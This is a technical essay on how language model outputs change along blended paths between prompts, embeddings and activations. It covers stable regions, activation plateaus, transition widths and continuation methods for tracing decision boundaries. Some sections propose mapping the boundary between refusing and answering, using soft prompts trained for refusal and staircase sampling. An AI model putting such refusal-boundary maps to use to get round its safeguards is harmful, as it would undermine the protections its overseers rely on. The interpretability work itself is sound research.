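Marro and colleagues first asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits the sentence "apple apple apple apple" mentions. As they shrank the duration of the four words from 1 toward 0.1, the model's most likely answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. They repeated the test with 200 word-counting tasks on Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi 3 Medium, Gemma 1 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, leaving out words that a tokenizer split into pieces. If a model treated words as indivisible units, its answer would stay the same at every duration.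 On average, the models gave 2.9 times as many distinct answers as that would predict, with ratios from 1.85 for Mistral to 3.60 for Llama 2.

That count includes numbers that make no sense, such as 7 for a list of four words. Without them, the average ratio is 2.7 and Gemma 1's ratio falls from 1.95 to 1.34, so the evidence for Gemma 1 is weak.

Longer units behaved similarly. When the steps of how-to tutorials were shortened, the models gave 3.28 times as many distinct step counts as the discrete view predicts, or 3.05 times with implausible counts removed. When Llama 2 was asked for 24 plus 13, the first digit of its answer changed from 3 to 2 as the "13" was shortened, as if it were adding a one-digit number. Across 100 word problems with sums, a misread first digit became more likely than the correct one at some duration in 88% of the usable cases. The rate for Llama 3 was only 29%,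 because its tokenizer stores a two-digit number as a single token, which leaves no separate digits to merge.

I think these results are weaker evidence about half-words than Marro and colleagues suggest. Shortening a list of apples reduces the attention it receives and narrows the span of positions it covers. A model that counts by either cue will report fewer apples, whether or not it represents anything like half an apple. Most of the models did pass through sensible answers on the way instead of producing noise, which is useful for building paths. Moving a whole prompt by up to 10 positions barely changed the output, while stretching it had a visible effect, so the spacing between tokens is one of the things to hold fixed when comparing blends.

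One possible way to join prompts of unequal length is to gradually increase the duration of the extra word in the longer prompt from 0 to 1. At 0, the word receives no attention and the later words have the same positions as they would without it, so both ends of the path should pass the endpoint check. This is untested. Marro and colleagues discarded unequal pairs and never shortened a token below a tenth of its normal duration. The method also needs a model that accepts fractional positions, which rules out models such as GPT-2 that look positions up in a learned table.

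### Blending one word

Marro and colleagues tested continuity in space by blending the vectors for "apples" and "bananas", which changes only one word's vector in the prompt. Llama 3 answered "yes" all along the path when asked whether the blend was a fruit, but not when asked whether it was red.

The best-known result came from asking for the blend's most common color. Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered "green" for some blends between apples (red) and bananas (yellow), and Gemma 2 partly did so. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow.

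A simpler possible explanation is that apples and unripe bananas are both often green, so averaging their color probabilities can make green the most likely answer without any new fruit. As a made-up example, suppose a model gives apples a 50% chance of being red and a 30% chance of being green, and gives bananas a 50% chance of being yellow and a 30% chance of being green. The average is 30% for green and 25% each for red and yellow. When the prompt asked the models to repeat the blended word, they produced only words related to apples and bananas, with no third fruit.

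The 50 pairs of objects offer a better test of whether the models are just averaging, because an average cannot leave the range between its two endpoints. Marro and colleagues checked 40 steps along each path and found that the probability of "yes" or "no" left that range by at least 0.05 in 21% of the questions (32% for Llama 3 and 10% for Gemma 2). The models are therefore doing something other than averaging in those cases. It is harder to tell whether their behavior is coherent, since almost any curved function can overshoot its endpoints.

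All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and the tests measured next-token probabilities rather than full replies. The tests included no questions that a model would refuse. They also can't distinguish a model that reads a blend as something intermediate from one that reads it as one of the two words.

Two later studies suggest the second. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave QwQ-32B blends with 60% of one token and 40% of another. Traces of both tokens grew during the first two or three layers, and then the heavier one dominated. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) also found that blends behaved almost exactly like their heaviest token, in QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B. However, their blends were mostly lopsided. In QwQ-32B the mixing weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, the entropy of a two-token blend of about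 96% to 4%, so the result is weak evidence about the middle of a path. If the model does treat a balanced blend as just one of its words, a crossing near $s = 0.5$ may mark where the dominant word changes, without the model ever processing an intermediate request.

### Vector norms

Points on a straight line between two vectors can also have a smaller norm (length) than either endpoint. If both endpoints have norm $r$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the midpoint has norm $r\cos(\theta/2)$, which is 71% of $r$ when the vectors are perpendicular.

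Blended embeddings can come close to this case. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured blends in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by filling in masked positions. Each blend averaged the mask token's embedding with a mixture of the embeddings of the four most likely words. These two vectors were 89° apart on average, and the blend's norm was smaller than both of theirs at 99.4% of positions. The blend also covered 60% of the angle from the mask to the word mixture, presumably because the word mixtures had larger norms. So $s = 0.5$ need not be the halfway point in direction.

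It is unclear how much the shrinkage matters. Most current models rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, so the shrinkage doesn't affect that layer's calculations. But the residual stream keeps the original vector, and what the layer adds to it has a larger relative effect if the vector is short.

To preserve the norm, one can follow an arc. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of equal norm, the arc is

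$$x(s) = \frac{\sin\bigl((1-s)\theta\bigr)}{\sin\theta}\,a + \frac{\sin(s\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b.$$

If the norms differ, one can rotate the direction this way and change the norm separately. The arc has the same endpoints as the straight line, so it passes the same check, but it goes through different inputs between them.

So far researchers have used such paths mainly on activations inside the model. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates activations at constant norm to separate the effect of direction from that of size. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also uses circular paths, on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. It uses them because its straight paths ran out to very large vectors, where in some models a layer did little more than add a constant.

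A straight line between two activations may stay close to a sphere if the activations share a large common component, but this needs to be measured for each pair. Janiak and colleagues defend straight lines by arguing that most of them stay close to the sphere because the space has so many dimensions. High dimension alone has the opposite effect, because random directions are nearly perpendicular and a straight line between them cuts inside the sphere.

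The Qwen3 experiment only partly controlled for vector norms. Besides its path between two instructions, it included a path to an artificial endpoint whose vectors had the same norms as the original instruction's. This path was still a straight line, so the norms could dip along the way.

### Blending trained soft prompts

The endpoints can be soft prompts instead of text. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced prompt tuning, whichוplaces a few adjustable vectors in front of the text's embeddings and trains them by gradient descent on labeled examples while the model's own weights stay frozen. In their tests on T5 models, this matched training all the weights once models had billions of parameters. Soft prompts can be short. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, the 11-billion-parameter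 T5 scored the same on a standard language benchmark with 5 vectors as with 150.

To map a boundary, a researcher could train one soft prompt to produce refusals and another to produce answers, then blend them vector by vector. The researcher chooses the length of both prompts, so they can be made equal. But the order of the vectors is arbitrary, so the third vector of one prompt may have nothing to do with the third vector of the other. The endpoint check is also weaker, because it can confirm that each end reproduces the trained prompt's behavior, but there is no ordinary text to compare with.

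Some blends of soft prompts work. In *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022) trained soft prompts of about 204,000 numbers each on T0, a 3-billion-parameter model. For each new task they retrieved soft prompts from related tasks and used either the best match or a weighted average of several. Both gave a mean accuracy of 53.24% on 11 datasets, compared with 51.22% for T0 alone. The weighted average also made results less dependent on how the task was worded, cutting the standard deviation from 3.62 to 3.30 points. However, Ye and colleagues tested single mixtures of prompts that all seemed relevant to the task, and a path between prompts trained for opposite behaviors is a harder case.

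Training usually starts from random vectors, and two soft prompts with different starts will differ for reasons unrelated to their tasks. *Task Prompt Vectors* (2024) subtracts the random start $P_0$ from the trained prompt and keeps the difference $v$. On three model architectures these differences did not depend on the start, and adding those from several tasks gave competitive results. One could therefore put both behaviors on a common start:

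$$P(s) = P_0 + (1-s)\,v_A + s\,v_B.$$

Only the trained part changes along this path. The path is also a proposal, since adding tasks together differs from moving from one behavior to its opposite.

### Mixing activations after an early layer

Janiak and colleagues blend first-layer activations rather than the inputs. They run prompts $A$ and $B$ and record the residual stream after the first layer at each prompt's last token. They then run $A$ again, replacing its recorded vector with a blend of the two. They test 50 blends per pair on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

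This is a path between two prompts only if inserting $B$'s last vector into the run on $A$ reproduces prompt $B$ exactly. That holds for one of their pairs, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", because the prompts differ only in the last word and earlier positions can't depend on it. Their larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages. There, the far end of each path combined $B$'s last vector with $A$'s first nine tokens, which no prompt produces. The sharp changes they found are real properties of the model, but they aren't switches between prompt $A$ and prompt $B$. Blending the vectors at every position would make each path end at prompt $B$.

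### Slices through three inputs

A path shows where a boundary crosses one line. To see its shape, one needs at least a plane, such as the slice $X = A + \alpha(B-A) + \beta(C-P)$. The projection of $C$ onto the line $AB$ is

$$P = A + \frac{(C-A)\cdot(B-A)}{\lVert B-A\rVert^2}\,(B-A).$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the straight path from $A$ to $B$, and $C$ lies at $\beta = 1$, directly above or below $P$. Janiak and colleagues varied both coordinates from −0.25 to 1.25 to include some of the area around the three points. These planes come from research on image classifiers, where *Model X-ray* (2024) describes a plane passing through images of a frog, a ship and a dog.

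A slice at the input requires three prompts with the same number of tokens, which are harder to find than two. But each point is a complete input, so one run is enough to compute $g$ there. Janiak and colleagues needed three runs per point because their vectors covered only the last token and they compared the output with each corner in that corner's own context. The colors at a single point on their map therefore come from up to three different contexts.

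If $C$ lies almost on the line $AB$, then $C - P$ is tiny and mostly reflects incidental differences between the prompts, yet the plot stretches it to full height. One unit of $\alpha$ covers the distance from $A$ to $B$, while one unit of $\beta$ covers the distance from $P$ to $C$. Unless the axes are drawn to scale, a boundary that looks close to $A$ in one direction may be farther away than one that looks distant in the other.

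## How sharply models switch along a path

A transformer's output can't jump along a continuous path, but it can change so fast that it seems to. The output might change gradually from one answer to another over half of the path, or stay near the first answer almost to the middle and then switch within a hundredth of the path. In experiments so far, most of the change often happens in a short stretch, with less change on either side, but these experiments used small models and mostly measured next-token predictions.

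### Transition width

Some of the apparent suddenness comes from the arithmetic of probabilities. If $g$ is the log-odds of a behavior, the probability of that behavior is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},$$

an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Suppose that $g$ rises steadily along the path, so that $g(s) = k(s - s^*)$, where $s^*$ is the crossing. The probability reaches 10% at $g = -2.2$ and 90% at $g = 2.2$, which makes the transition width

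$$w = \frac{4.39}{k}.$$

If the log-odds rise from −20 to 20 over the whole path, then $k = 40$ and the width is 0.11:

| $s$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −8 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Probability | 0.03% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98.2% | 99.97% |

Along a path, the probability can stay nearly flat, jump, and flatten again even when the log-odds rise at a constant rate. Plotting the log-odds is therefore necessary to tell whether the model is more sensitive in the middle. If the log-odds form a straight line, the jump comes from the sigmoid that converts them to probabilities, whereas a line that steepens near the crossing shows that the model contributed too.

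The transition width is a fraction of the path, so it depends on the endpoints. Moving both endpoints halfway toward the crossing doubles the width without changing the model. Multiplying the width by the path's length gives a distance in embedding space, which is easier to compare between paths in the same model. A path on which the probability never reaches 90% has no transition width, and a path with several crossings needs a width for each.

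Marro and colleagues used a related measure on their 50 pairs of objects, dividing the steepest slope of the "yes" or "no" score by the score's total range. For a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1, this equals about $1.1/w$. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 had the steepest curves, and the other four models were similar to one another. The spacing of the points limits any such measurement. With 40 steps, a complete switch within one step gives a slope of 40, even if the real switch is narrower.

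### From addition to subtraction

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* contains the experiment closest to mapping a boundary at a language model's input. It tested Qwen3-4B along a path from "Perform addition modulo 17." to "Perform subtraction modulo 17." and a second path to an artificial endpoint. Each path had 21 points. The prompts contained 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 worked examples of addition, with eight prompts for each number of examples, for a total of 2,016 inputs.

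Addition, subtraction and multiplication gave different answers to every question, so the answer revealed which operation the model was favoring. The model didn't write replies. Instead, the experiment supplied each candidate answer and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens. It then measured how fast the log-probability of the correct sum $y^*$ changed between neighboring points:

$$\hat L_j = \frac{\bigl|\log p(y^* \mid E(s_{j+1})) - \log p(y^* \mid E(s_j))\bigr|}{\lVert E(s_{j+1}) - E(s_j)\rVert}.$$

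The numerator is the change over one step, and the denominator is the distance moved in embedding space. The same calculation with the log-odds of subtraction over addition gives a second sensitivity. These are the averages over all six numbers of examples:

| Path and measure | First quarter | Middle half | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| To subtraction: log-probability of the sum | 3.7 | 20.7 | 7.5 |
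| To subtraction: log-odds | 3.7 | 26.5 | 7.4 |
| To artificial endpoint: log-probability of the sum | 1.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| To artificial endpoint: log-odds | 1.2 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

On the path to subtraction, the log-odds changed seven times as fast in the middle as in the first quarter. A sigmoid can't be the cause, because this measurement doesn't pass through one. All the steps have the same length, so the middle half of the path accounts for about 83% of the total movement in the log-odds, compared with 50% if the change were steady. In the example with log-odds from −20 to 20, concentrating 83% of the rise in the middle half would reduce the transition width from 0.11 to about 0.07.

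The straight path explains a little of the steepness. Blended vectors are shortest near the middle, so once the model rescales them, each step there turns them through a larger angle. For two perpendicular embeddings of equal norm, the blended vector turns about 1.4 times as fast in the middle half of the path as in the first quarter, but the measured difference is far larger.

The steep part is less clearly a switch from addition to subtraction. The artificial endpoint was not an instruction to subtract, yet the path to it was also five to six times as steep in the middle. The steep part might therefore mark where the addition instruction loses its effect, regardless of what is at the other end of the path. The worked examples also demonstrate addition at every point on the path, so a model that has seen 32 of them might keep adding even when the instruction is to subtract.

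The published averages don't show how many prompts crossed from one answer to the other, where they crossed, or how wide the transitions were. The average over the ten steps in the middle half of the path would be the same whether the log-odds changed evenly across all ten or entirely in one. Measuring the widths would require a finer grid around each crossing and separate results for each prompt.

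### Stable regions

Researchers had already seen flat stretches and steep borders inside models, and in 2024 Janiak and colleagues named the flat parts stable regions. They blended the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer. For each blend, they measured how far the model's final state had moved from its state for prompt $A$, then divided by the distance at the far end of the path. This relative distance runs from 0 to 1, so a steady change has a slope of 1 everywhere.

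In Qwen2-0.5B, moving from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same prompt with "in" in place of "very" produced a flat stretch, a sharp jump and another flat stretch. The model's top prediction was "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second. The difference between the scores of these two words, which is their log-odds, followed a similar curve, so here too the sigmoid alone does not explain the jump. Between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

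In the larger test, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, larger OLMo and Qwen2 models had steeper jumps. With random weights, the OLMo models changed almost linearly from one end of the path to the other. The jumps sharpened during training, and the sharpening leveled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The median of each pair's steepest slope also rose, so the median curve did not look sharper only because the jumps in different pairs had moved closer together.

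Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the jumps. Among the unrelated passages, pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while pairs above 10 had different last tokens. But the method swaps only the last token's vector, after a single layer, when the vector still depends heavily on the token itself. Two passages ending in "the" would start with similar vectors whatever they were about. The "mist" and "dust" pair is a better test, but there were only three such pairs, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues guess that more capable models make finer distinctions between similar prompts.

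Each layer of a transformer has thousands of gates, units whose output depends strongly on whether their input is positive or negative. Along a path between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, while the output typically jumped once. The jumps don't come from a single unit switching on, and a map of where every gate switches would show far more boundaries than the model's behavior has.

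Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* has since found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. It rotated activations at constant norm instead of blending them in a straight line. The different result for Gemma may be due to this method or to the version of Gemma tested.

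### Plateaus around real activations

A path can also start at a single activation and move away in a random direction. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) did this in GPT-2 small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. The output barely changed until they had rotated a real activation by about 40°, and this flat area around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector with matching statistics, the output began to change immediately.

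Heimersheim and Mendel proposed that plateaus are a form of error correction. On this theory, a model stores more features (directions that stand for concepts) than its vectors have dimensions. The directions overlap, so each active feature slightly activates others, and the model has to suppress these faint signals. A small random push spreads over many features and stays below the threshold for each, so the output doesn't change. They also warned that the explanation might be trivial, since GPT-2 might just behave oddly on unfamiliar activations.

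If the theory is right, a push along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large push split between two. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tested this with directions for concepts such as gender and wealth. It described the plateau's edge by an exponent $p$ in

$$u^p + v^p = 1,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the distances moved along the two directions, each divided by the distance at which that direction alone leaves the plateau. At $p = 2$ the edge is a circle in these units, and mixing gives no protection. Concept directions had a median of 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 2.02 for random directions.

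The effect is small. At $p = 2.30$, an even mixture has to go only about 5% farther than a single direction to reach the edge of a plateau. The paper argues that the true figure is higher because its concept directions only approximate the model's features. It also acknowledges that plateaus could reflect learned robustness without any error correction. Because the distance to a plateau's edge depends on the direction, a single path can't measure how large the plateau is.

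### How layers sharpen a switch

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce the flat stretches. The curves became gradually sharper as the number of layers between the blend and the measurement increased. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, which transforms each token's vector separately. The researchers froze each kind of block in turn by fixing its outputs at their average over the path. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect, while freezing the MLP blocks removed the flat stretches completely.

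Many layers that each sharpen the switch slightly can together make it steep, because their slopes multiply. If each of 30 layers stretched the middle of the path by 10% relative to its ends, the total stretch would be $1.1^{30}$, or about 17 times. This may help explain why OLMo-7B, with 32 layers, has sharper jumps than OLMo-1B, with 16. Depth can't be the only cause, though, since Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B differ in sharpness but both have 28 layers. The multiplication of slopes also suggests that blends made at the input, which pass through every layer, should switch at least as sharply as blends made later. Nobody has compared the two on the same prompts.

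Training could produce this stretching because a model does better when it can tell apart inputs that require different outputs. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found that networks trained to classify images expand the space around the borders between classes. Shinkle and Heimersheim saw a comparable pattern in GPT-2 Large, where the MLP blocks were most sensitive at the jump. The resemblance is suggestive, but a language model has thousands of possible next tokens, and the borders between them are less clearly labeled than those between image classes.

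Finlayson and colleagues tested newer models by drawing a circle through two activations and passing points on it through several layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the output changed slowly near each real activation and quickly between them. Pairs of artificial activations with statistics similar to the real ones usually lacked this fast stretch. The height of the peak in speed was enough to separate real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of at least 0.938. This difference was absent after only one layer, which fits the idea that the effect builds up with depth.

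They also linked the fast stretches to a change in output language. When they moved Llama activations along a direction from English to Chinese, the likeliest next token was usually English in the first slow region and Chinese in the second. To test whether the regions mattered, they pushed each English activation to the slowest point of the neighboring region. On web text, this made the next token Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% when they pushed every activation by the best single distance. On Wikipedia text, the rates were 69.1% and 68.1%. The regions therefore help predict the switch, but a fixed distance works almost as well.

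These results are a reason to be cautious about endpoints that no text produces. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built activations from components extracted by an interpretability tool and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. A path between two trained soft prompts might also lack the flat ends seen on paths between real prompts, which would make its transition wider or harder to recognize.

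### Refusals and longer replies

Neither the Qwen3 experiment nor the study of stable regions included refusals. Both measured short answers or internal states instead of full replies, and the largest model in either had 7 billion parameters. Frontier models may switch more sharply if the trend with size continues, but extrapolating from 7 billion parameters is risky.

A reply of many sentences can also have a different width from its first word. Consider a made-up model that has ten independent chances to break off and refuse, each with probability $q$. The probability that it refuses at some point is

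$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{10}.$$

If a reply has ten independent chances to refuse, each with probability $q$, the probability of at least one refusal reaches 50% when $q$ is only 6.7%. If the log-odds of $q$ rise linearly from −20 to 20 along the path, the whole reply crosses 50% earlier than a single chance does, by 0.066 of the path's length, and the width of the transition from 10% to 90% falls from 0.11 to 0.08. Real chances to refuse are not independent, and a model that has started to comply may become less likely to stop. The example shows only that a sharp switch in the first token doesn't determine the location or width of the switch in complete replies.

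### Switches at the scale of rounding

At very small scales, a computed switch is no longer smooth. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in steps so small that rounding erased most of them, leaving the model's final state exactly unchanged. A few steps made it jump. These jumps were small, but dividing them by the even smaller steps gave average slopes in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

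They then adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two next tokens were nearly tied, and mapped the top token on a square grid extending $10^{-8}$ in each direction, with points $10^{-10}$ apart. The map showed 779 to 866 separate patches, depending on the plane, rather than two areas divided by one line. Neighboring points had different top tokens about 16% of the time.

This speckling has little effect on a transition that covers a tenth or even a thousandth of a path, but it limits how precisely anyone can locate a crossing. It can also distort slopes estimated from two nearby points. If the points are too close together, the estimate will usually be zero and occasionally enormous. They need to be far enough apart for the change in the model's output to exceed the rounding error, but much closer together than the transition width.

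## Following a boundary with continuation methods

A crossing on one path is a single point on the boundary. To trace the boundary from there, one can move a short distance along it, correct the small error this causes, and repeat. Engineers and applied mathematicians have followed curves this way for decades. No published study seems to have done this for the boundary between two behaviors of a language model, such as refusing and answering, so its use here is a proposal based on methods tested on other systems.

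### Finding the first crossing

Besides apples and bananas, Marro and colleagues blended "cats" and "dogs". The models treated every blend as an animal, but their answer to whether it meows depended on the blend's position along the path. Suppose the log-odds of "yes, it meows" are positive at "cats" and negative at "dogs". Bisection can narrow down the point where they cross zero to 1/1,024 of the path in ten tests, while an evenly spaced scan would need about a thousand. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of search to locate the boundaries of image classifiers.

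Bisection finds one crossing but doesn't show whether there are others. A limit on the steepness of $g$ would rule out crossings on parts of the path. For example, if $g$ is 5 at some point and its slope never exceeds 100, the nearest crossing is at least 0.05 away. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) uses such a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, to decide how finely to sample a path between two inputs. For language models there is no comparably useful limit, so a scan can miss a pair of crossings that lie close together.

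Bisection is unreliable when replies are random. Researchers who study human perception have the same problem, because people don't always give the same answer to a faint sound or a small difference. They often use a staircase procedure, which makes the task harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (2020) describes one that measured how different the correlations in two scatterplots must be before people can tell which is higher.

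To apply this to refusals, an experimenter repeatedly samples one reply at the current point on the path. After a refusal, the point moves a fixed step toward the answering end, and after an answer, it moves the same step back. Where the model refuses 70% of the time, the point drifts toward the answering end. The drift stops at the crossing, where refusals and answers are equally likely.

A staircase can also find the ends of the transition. If the point moves toward the answering end only after $n$ refusals in a row, and moves back after any answer, it settles where the refusal rate $p$ satisfies $p^n = 1/2$. This rate is 79% for $n = 3$ and 91% for $n = 7$, which is close to the upper end of the transition.

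*Readability Research* (2021) warns that a staircase may fail to converge on a good estimate if it starts far from the threshold or has a badly chosen step size. With a step of 0.01, a staircase that starts half the path away from the crossing needs at least 50 replies to reach it. One solution is to start with large steps and shrink them. Another is QUEST, which updates a statistical estimate of the threshold after every reply and converges faster.

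The number of replies needed is manageable. *Galvanic vestibular stimulation produces cross-modal improvements in visual thresholds* (2021) used 50 trials to measure each visual threshold in people and 100 to measure each auditory threshold, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers. By comparison, bisection with 100 replies at each of seven points would use 700. *Psychlab* (2018) measured thresholds in artificial agents this way, but nobody seems to have run a staircase along a path between two prompts.

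### From a crossing to a curve

In a slice, every input has two coordinates, $s$ and $t$, and the boundary is the set of points where $g(s,t) = 0$. This is one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions usually form a curve. The closest template for tracing such a curve comes from electrical engineering. Fisher and Hiskens (2025), in *Determining Disturbance Recovery Conditions by Inverse Sensitivity Minimization*, simulated a power grid with 39 connection points after a short circuit. The grid recovers only for some settings, so they varied two of them and traced the curve between recovery and failure.

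Recovery is a yes-or-no outcome, so Fisher and Hiskens first had to build a continuous function that reaches zero at the boundary. Near the boundary, tiny changes in the settings greatly change how the grid behaves after the fault. They measured this sensitivity and took its inverse, which falls to zero almost linearly as the settings approach the boundary. In a test with one setting, their search reached the boundary in three simulations.

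With a language model, $g$ could be the log-odds of refusal. The slopes along the two axes of the slice, $g_s$ and $g_t$, are dot products of the gradient (the list of slopes from a backward pass) with the two vectors that span the slice. The axes should have the same scale, so that a step of 0.1 is the same distance in every direction.

A made-up boundary shows how the tracing works:

$$g(s,t) = t - s^3 + 0.75\,s.$$

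Positive values mean refusal, and the coordinates include negative numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The boundary is the curve $t = s^3 - 0.75s$, which is shaped like an S lying on its side. It crosses the line $t = 0$ at $s = -0.87$, 0 and 0.87. As $s$ increases along that line, the model refuses, then answers, then refuses again, then answers.

The simplest way to follow the curve is to raise $t$ a little, search for the new crossing near the old one, and repeat. The implicit function theorem gives the conditions under which this works. If $g$ is smooth, $g = 0$ at a point and $g_s \neq 0$ there, then near that point the boundary is the graph of a function $s = S(t)$, whose slope is

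$$S'(t) = -\frac{g_t}{g_s}.$$

At $(-1, -0.25)$ the derivatives are $g_s = -2.25$ and $g_t = 1$, so the slope is 0.44. Raising $t$ by 0.05 moves the crossing about 0.02 to the right.

This works until the curve turns back at $(-0.5, 0.25)$. There the derivative $g_s$ is zero and the two left-hand crossings merge. Neither exists above $t = 0.25$. Such a turning point is called a fold, and the curve has another at $(0.5, -0.25)$. For every $t$ between −0.25 and 0.25 there are three crossings.

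A program that steps in $t$ can pass a fold without reporting an error. At $t = 0.24$ it has correctly followed the left-hand crossing to $s = -0.58$. It then raises $t$ to 0.26 and runs Newton's method from that value of $s$. The first Newton step goes to −0.502, where $g_s$ is almost zero. Dividing by that slope moves the next guess to 1.2, and the search converges to 1.004. This point is on the boundary, but it is on the far side of the S, so the program has skipped the part of the curve in between.

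Bisection and staircases also miss the middle crossing. Both start with refusal on the left and answers on the right, and both settle only where refusal changes to answers from left to right. At the middle crossing the order is reversed, so a staircase moves away from it, and bisection never keeps an interval with answers at its left end and refusal at its right. A method that can follow the curve around the fold reaches the middle crossing without a special search.

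### Pseudo-arclength continuation

Pseudo-arclength continuation avoids the trouble at folds by measuring progress along the curve itself, so neither $s$ nor $t$ has to keep increasing. *Numerical bifurcation analysis of post-contact states in mathematical models of Micro-Electromechanical Systems* (Naudet and Lindsay, 2023) gives the equations for large systems. With two unknowns, each step has four parts.

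**Tangent.** The gradient $(g_s, g_t)$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so turning it by a right angle gives the direction of the curve:

$$\tau = \frac{(g_t,\,-g_s)}{\sqrt{g_s^2 + g_t^2}}.$$

At $(-1, -0.25)$ the gradient is $(-2.25, 1)$ and $\tau = (0.406, 0.914)$. The opposite direction is equally valid, so after the first step the program picks whichever is closer to its previous direction.

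In the **predictor** step, the program moves a distance $h$ along the tangent. With $h = 0.1$, it arrives at about $(-0.959, -0.159)$. The boundary curves away from its tangent, so $g$ at this point is about 0.005 instead of zero.

**Corrector.** The program then searches for the boundary along the line through the predicted point $\hat p$ that is perpendicular to the tangent. It solves two equations in two unknowns,

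$$g(p) = 0, \qquad \tau \cdot (p - \hat p) = 0,$$

and each Newton step is the solution of

$$\begin{pmatrix} g_s & g_t \\ \tau_s & \tau_t \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \Delta s \\ \Delta t \end{pmatrix} = -\begin{pmatrix} g \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One Newton step moves the point to about $(-0.957, -0.160)$ and reduces $g$ to 0.00001.

**Step control.** If the corrector needs many iterations or fails, the program goes back and tries a shorter step. If the corrector converges at once, the next step can be longer.

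Repeating this with $h = 0.1$ gives the following points:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | −1.000 | −0.910 | −0.796 | −0.640 | −0.543 | −0.442 | −0.255 |
| $t$ | −0.250 | −0.071 | 0.093 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 |

Between steps 7 and 8, the program passes the fold, where $t$ starts to fall while $s$ keeps rising, and continues along the middle of the S. It covers the whole curve from $(-1, -0.25)$ to $(1, 0.25)$ in about 26 steps.

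The corrector still works at the fold because it never divides by $g_s$ alone. When all derivatives are taken at the same point, the determinant of its matrix is $-\sqrt{g_s^2 + g_t^2}$, which is zero only if both slopes are zero. At the fold, $g_t$ is still 1. *Condition Estimates for Pseudo-Arclength Continuation* bounds how sensitive the linear equations become in large systems, and its results support using the method on curves with simple folds.

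A very sharp turn is harder because the step may overshoot it, and the perpendicular line may then miss the curve. Raze, Abeloos and Kerschen (2024), in *Experimental continuation in nonlinear dynamics*, had this problem with an electronic circuit that imitates a vibrating spring. Their pseudo-arclength runs had trouble converging near the peak of the circuit's response, so they had to approach the peak separately from both sides. They suggest taking shorter steps or searching on a circle around the current point, which always contains a point on the curve if the curve runs in and out of the circle.

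*Neural Predictor-Corrector* (2026) describes the usual rules for choosing step lengths as often heuristic and proposes learning them by reinforcement learning instead. For a first map of a model's behavior, I would keep the simple rules, since it is easy to notice when the corrector fails and a shorter step usually fixes the problem.

### Differences from the usual application

Continuation methods come mostly from the study of equilibria, the states in which a system can rest. Naudet and Lindsay studied a tiny elastic plate that a voltage pulls toward a fixed surface. They described the plate's shape with $N$ numbers and treated the voltage as one more unknown. With $N$ equations for $N+1$ unknowns, the solutions form a curve, however large $N$ is. In the simplest version of the model, the curve has a fold at a critical voltage. Above that voltage, the plate has no resting shape that keeps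 it apart from the surface, so it snaps down.

Shahab and Susanto (2024) trace the Bratu equation, a textbook case, in *Neural networks for bifurcation and linear stability analysis of steady states*. In one dimension, the equation has two steady solutions when its parameter is below 3.51, one at 3.51, and none above it.

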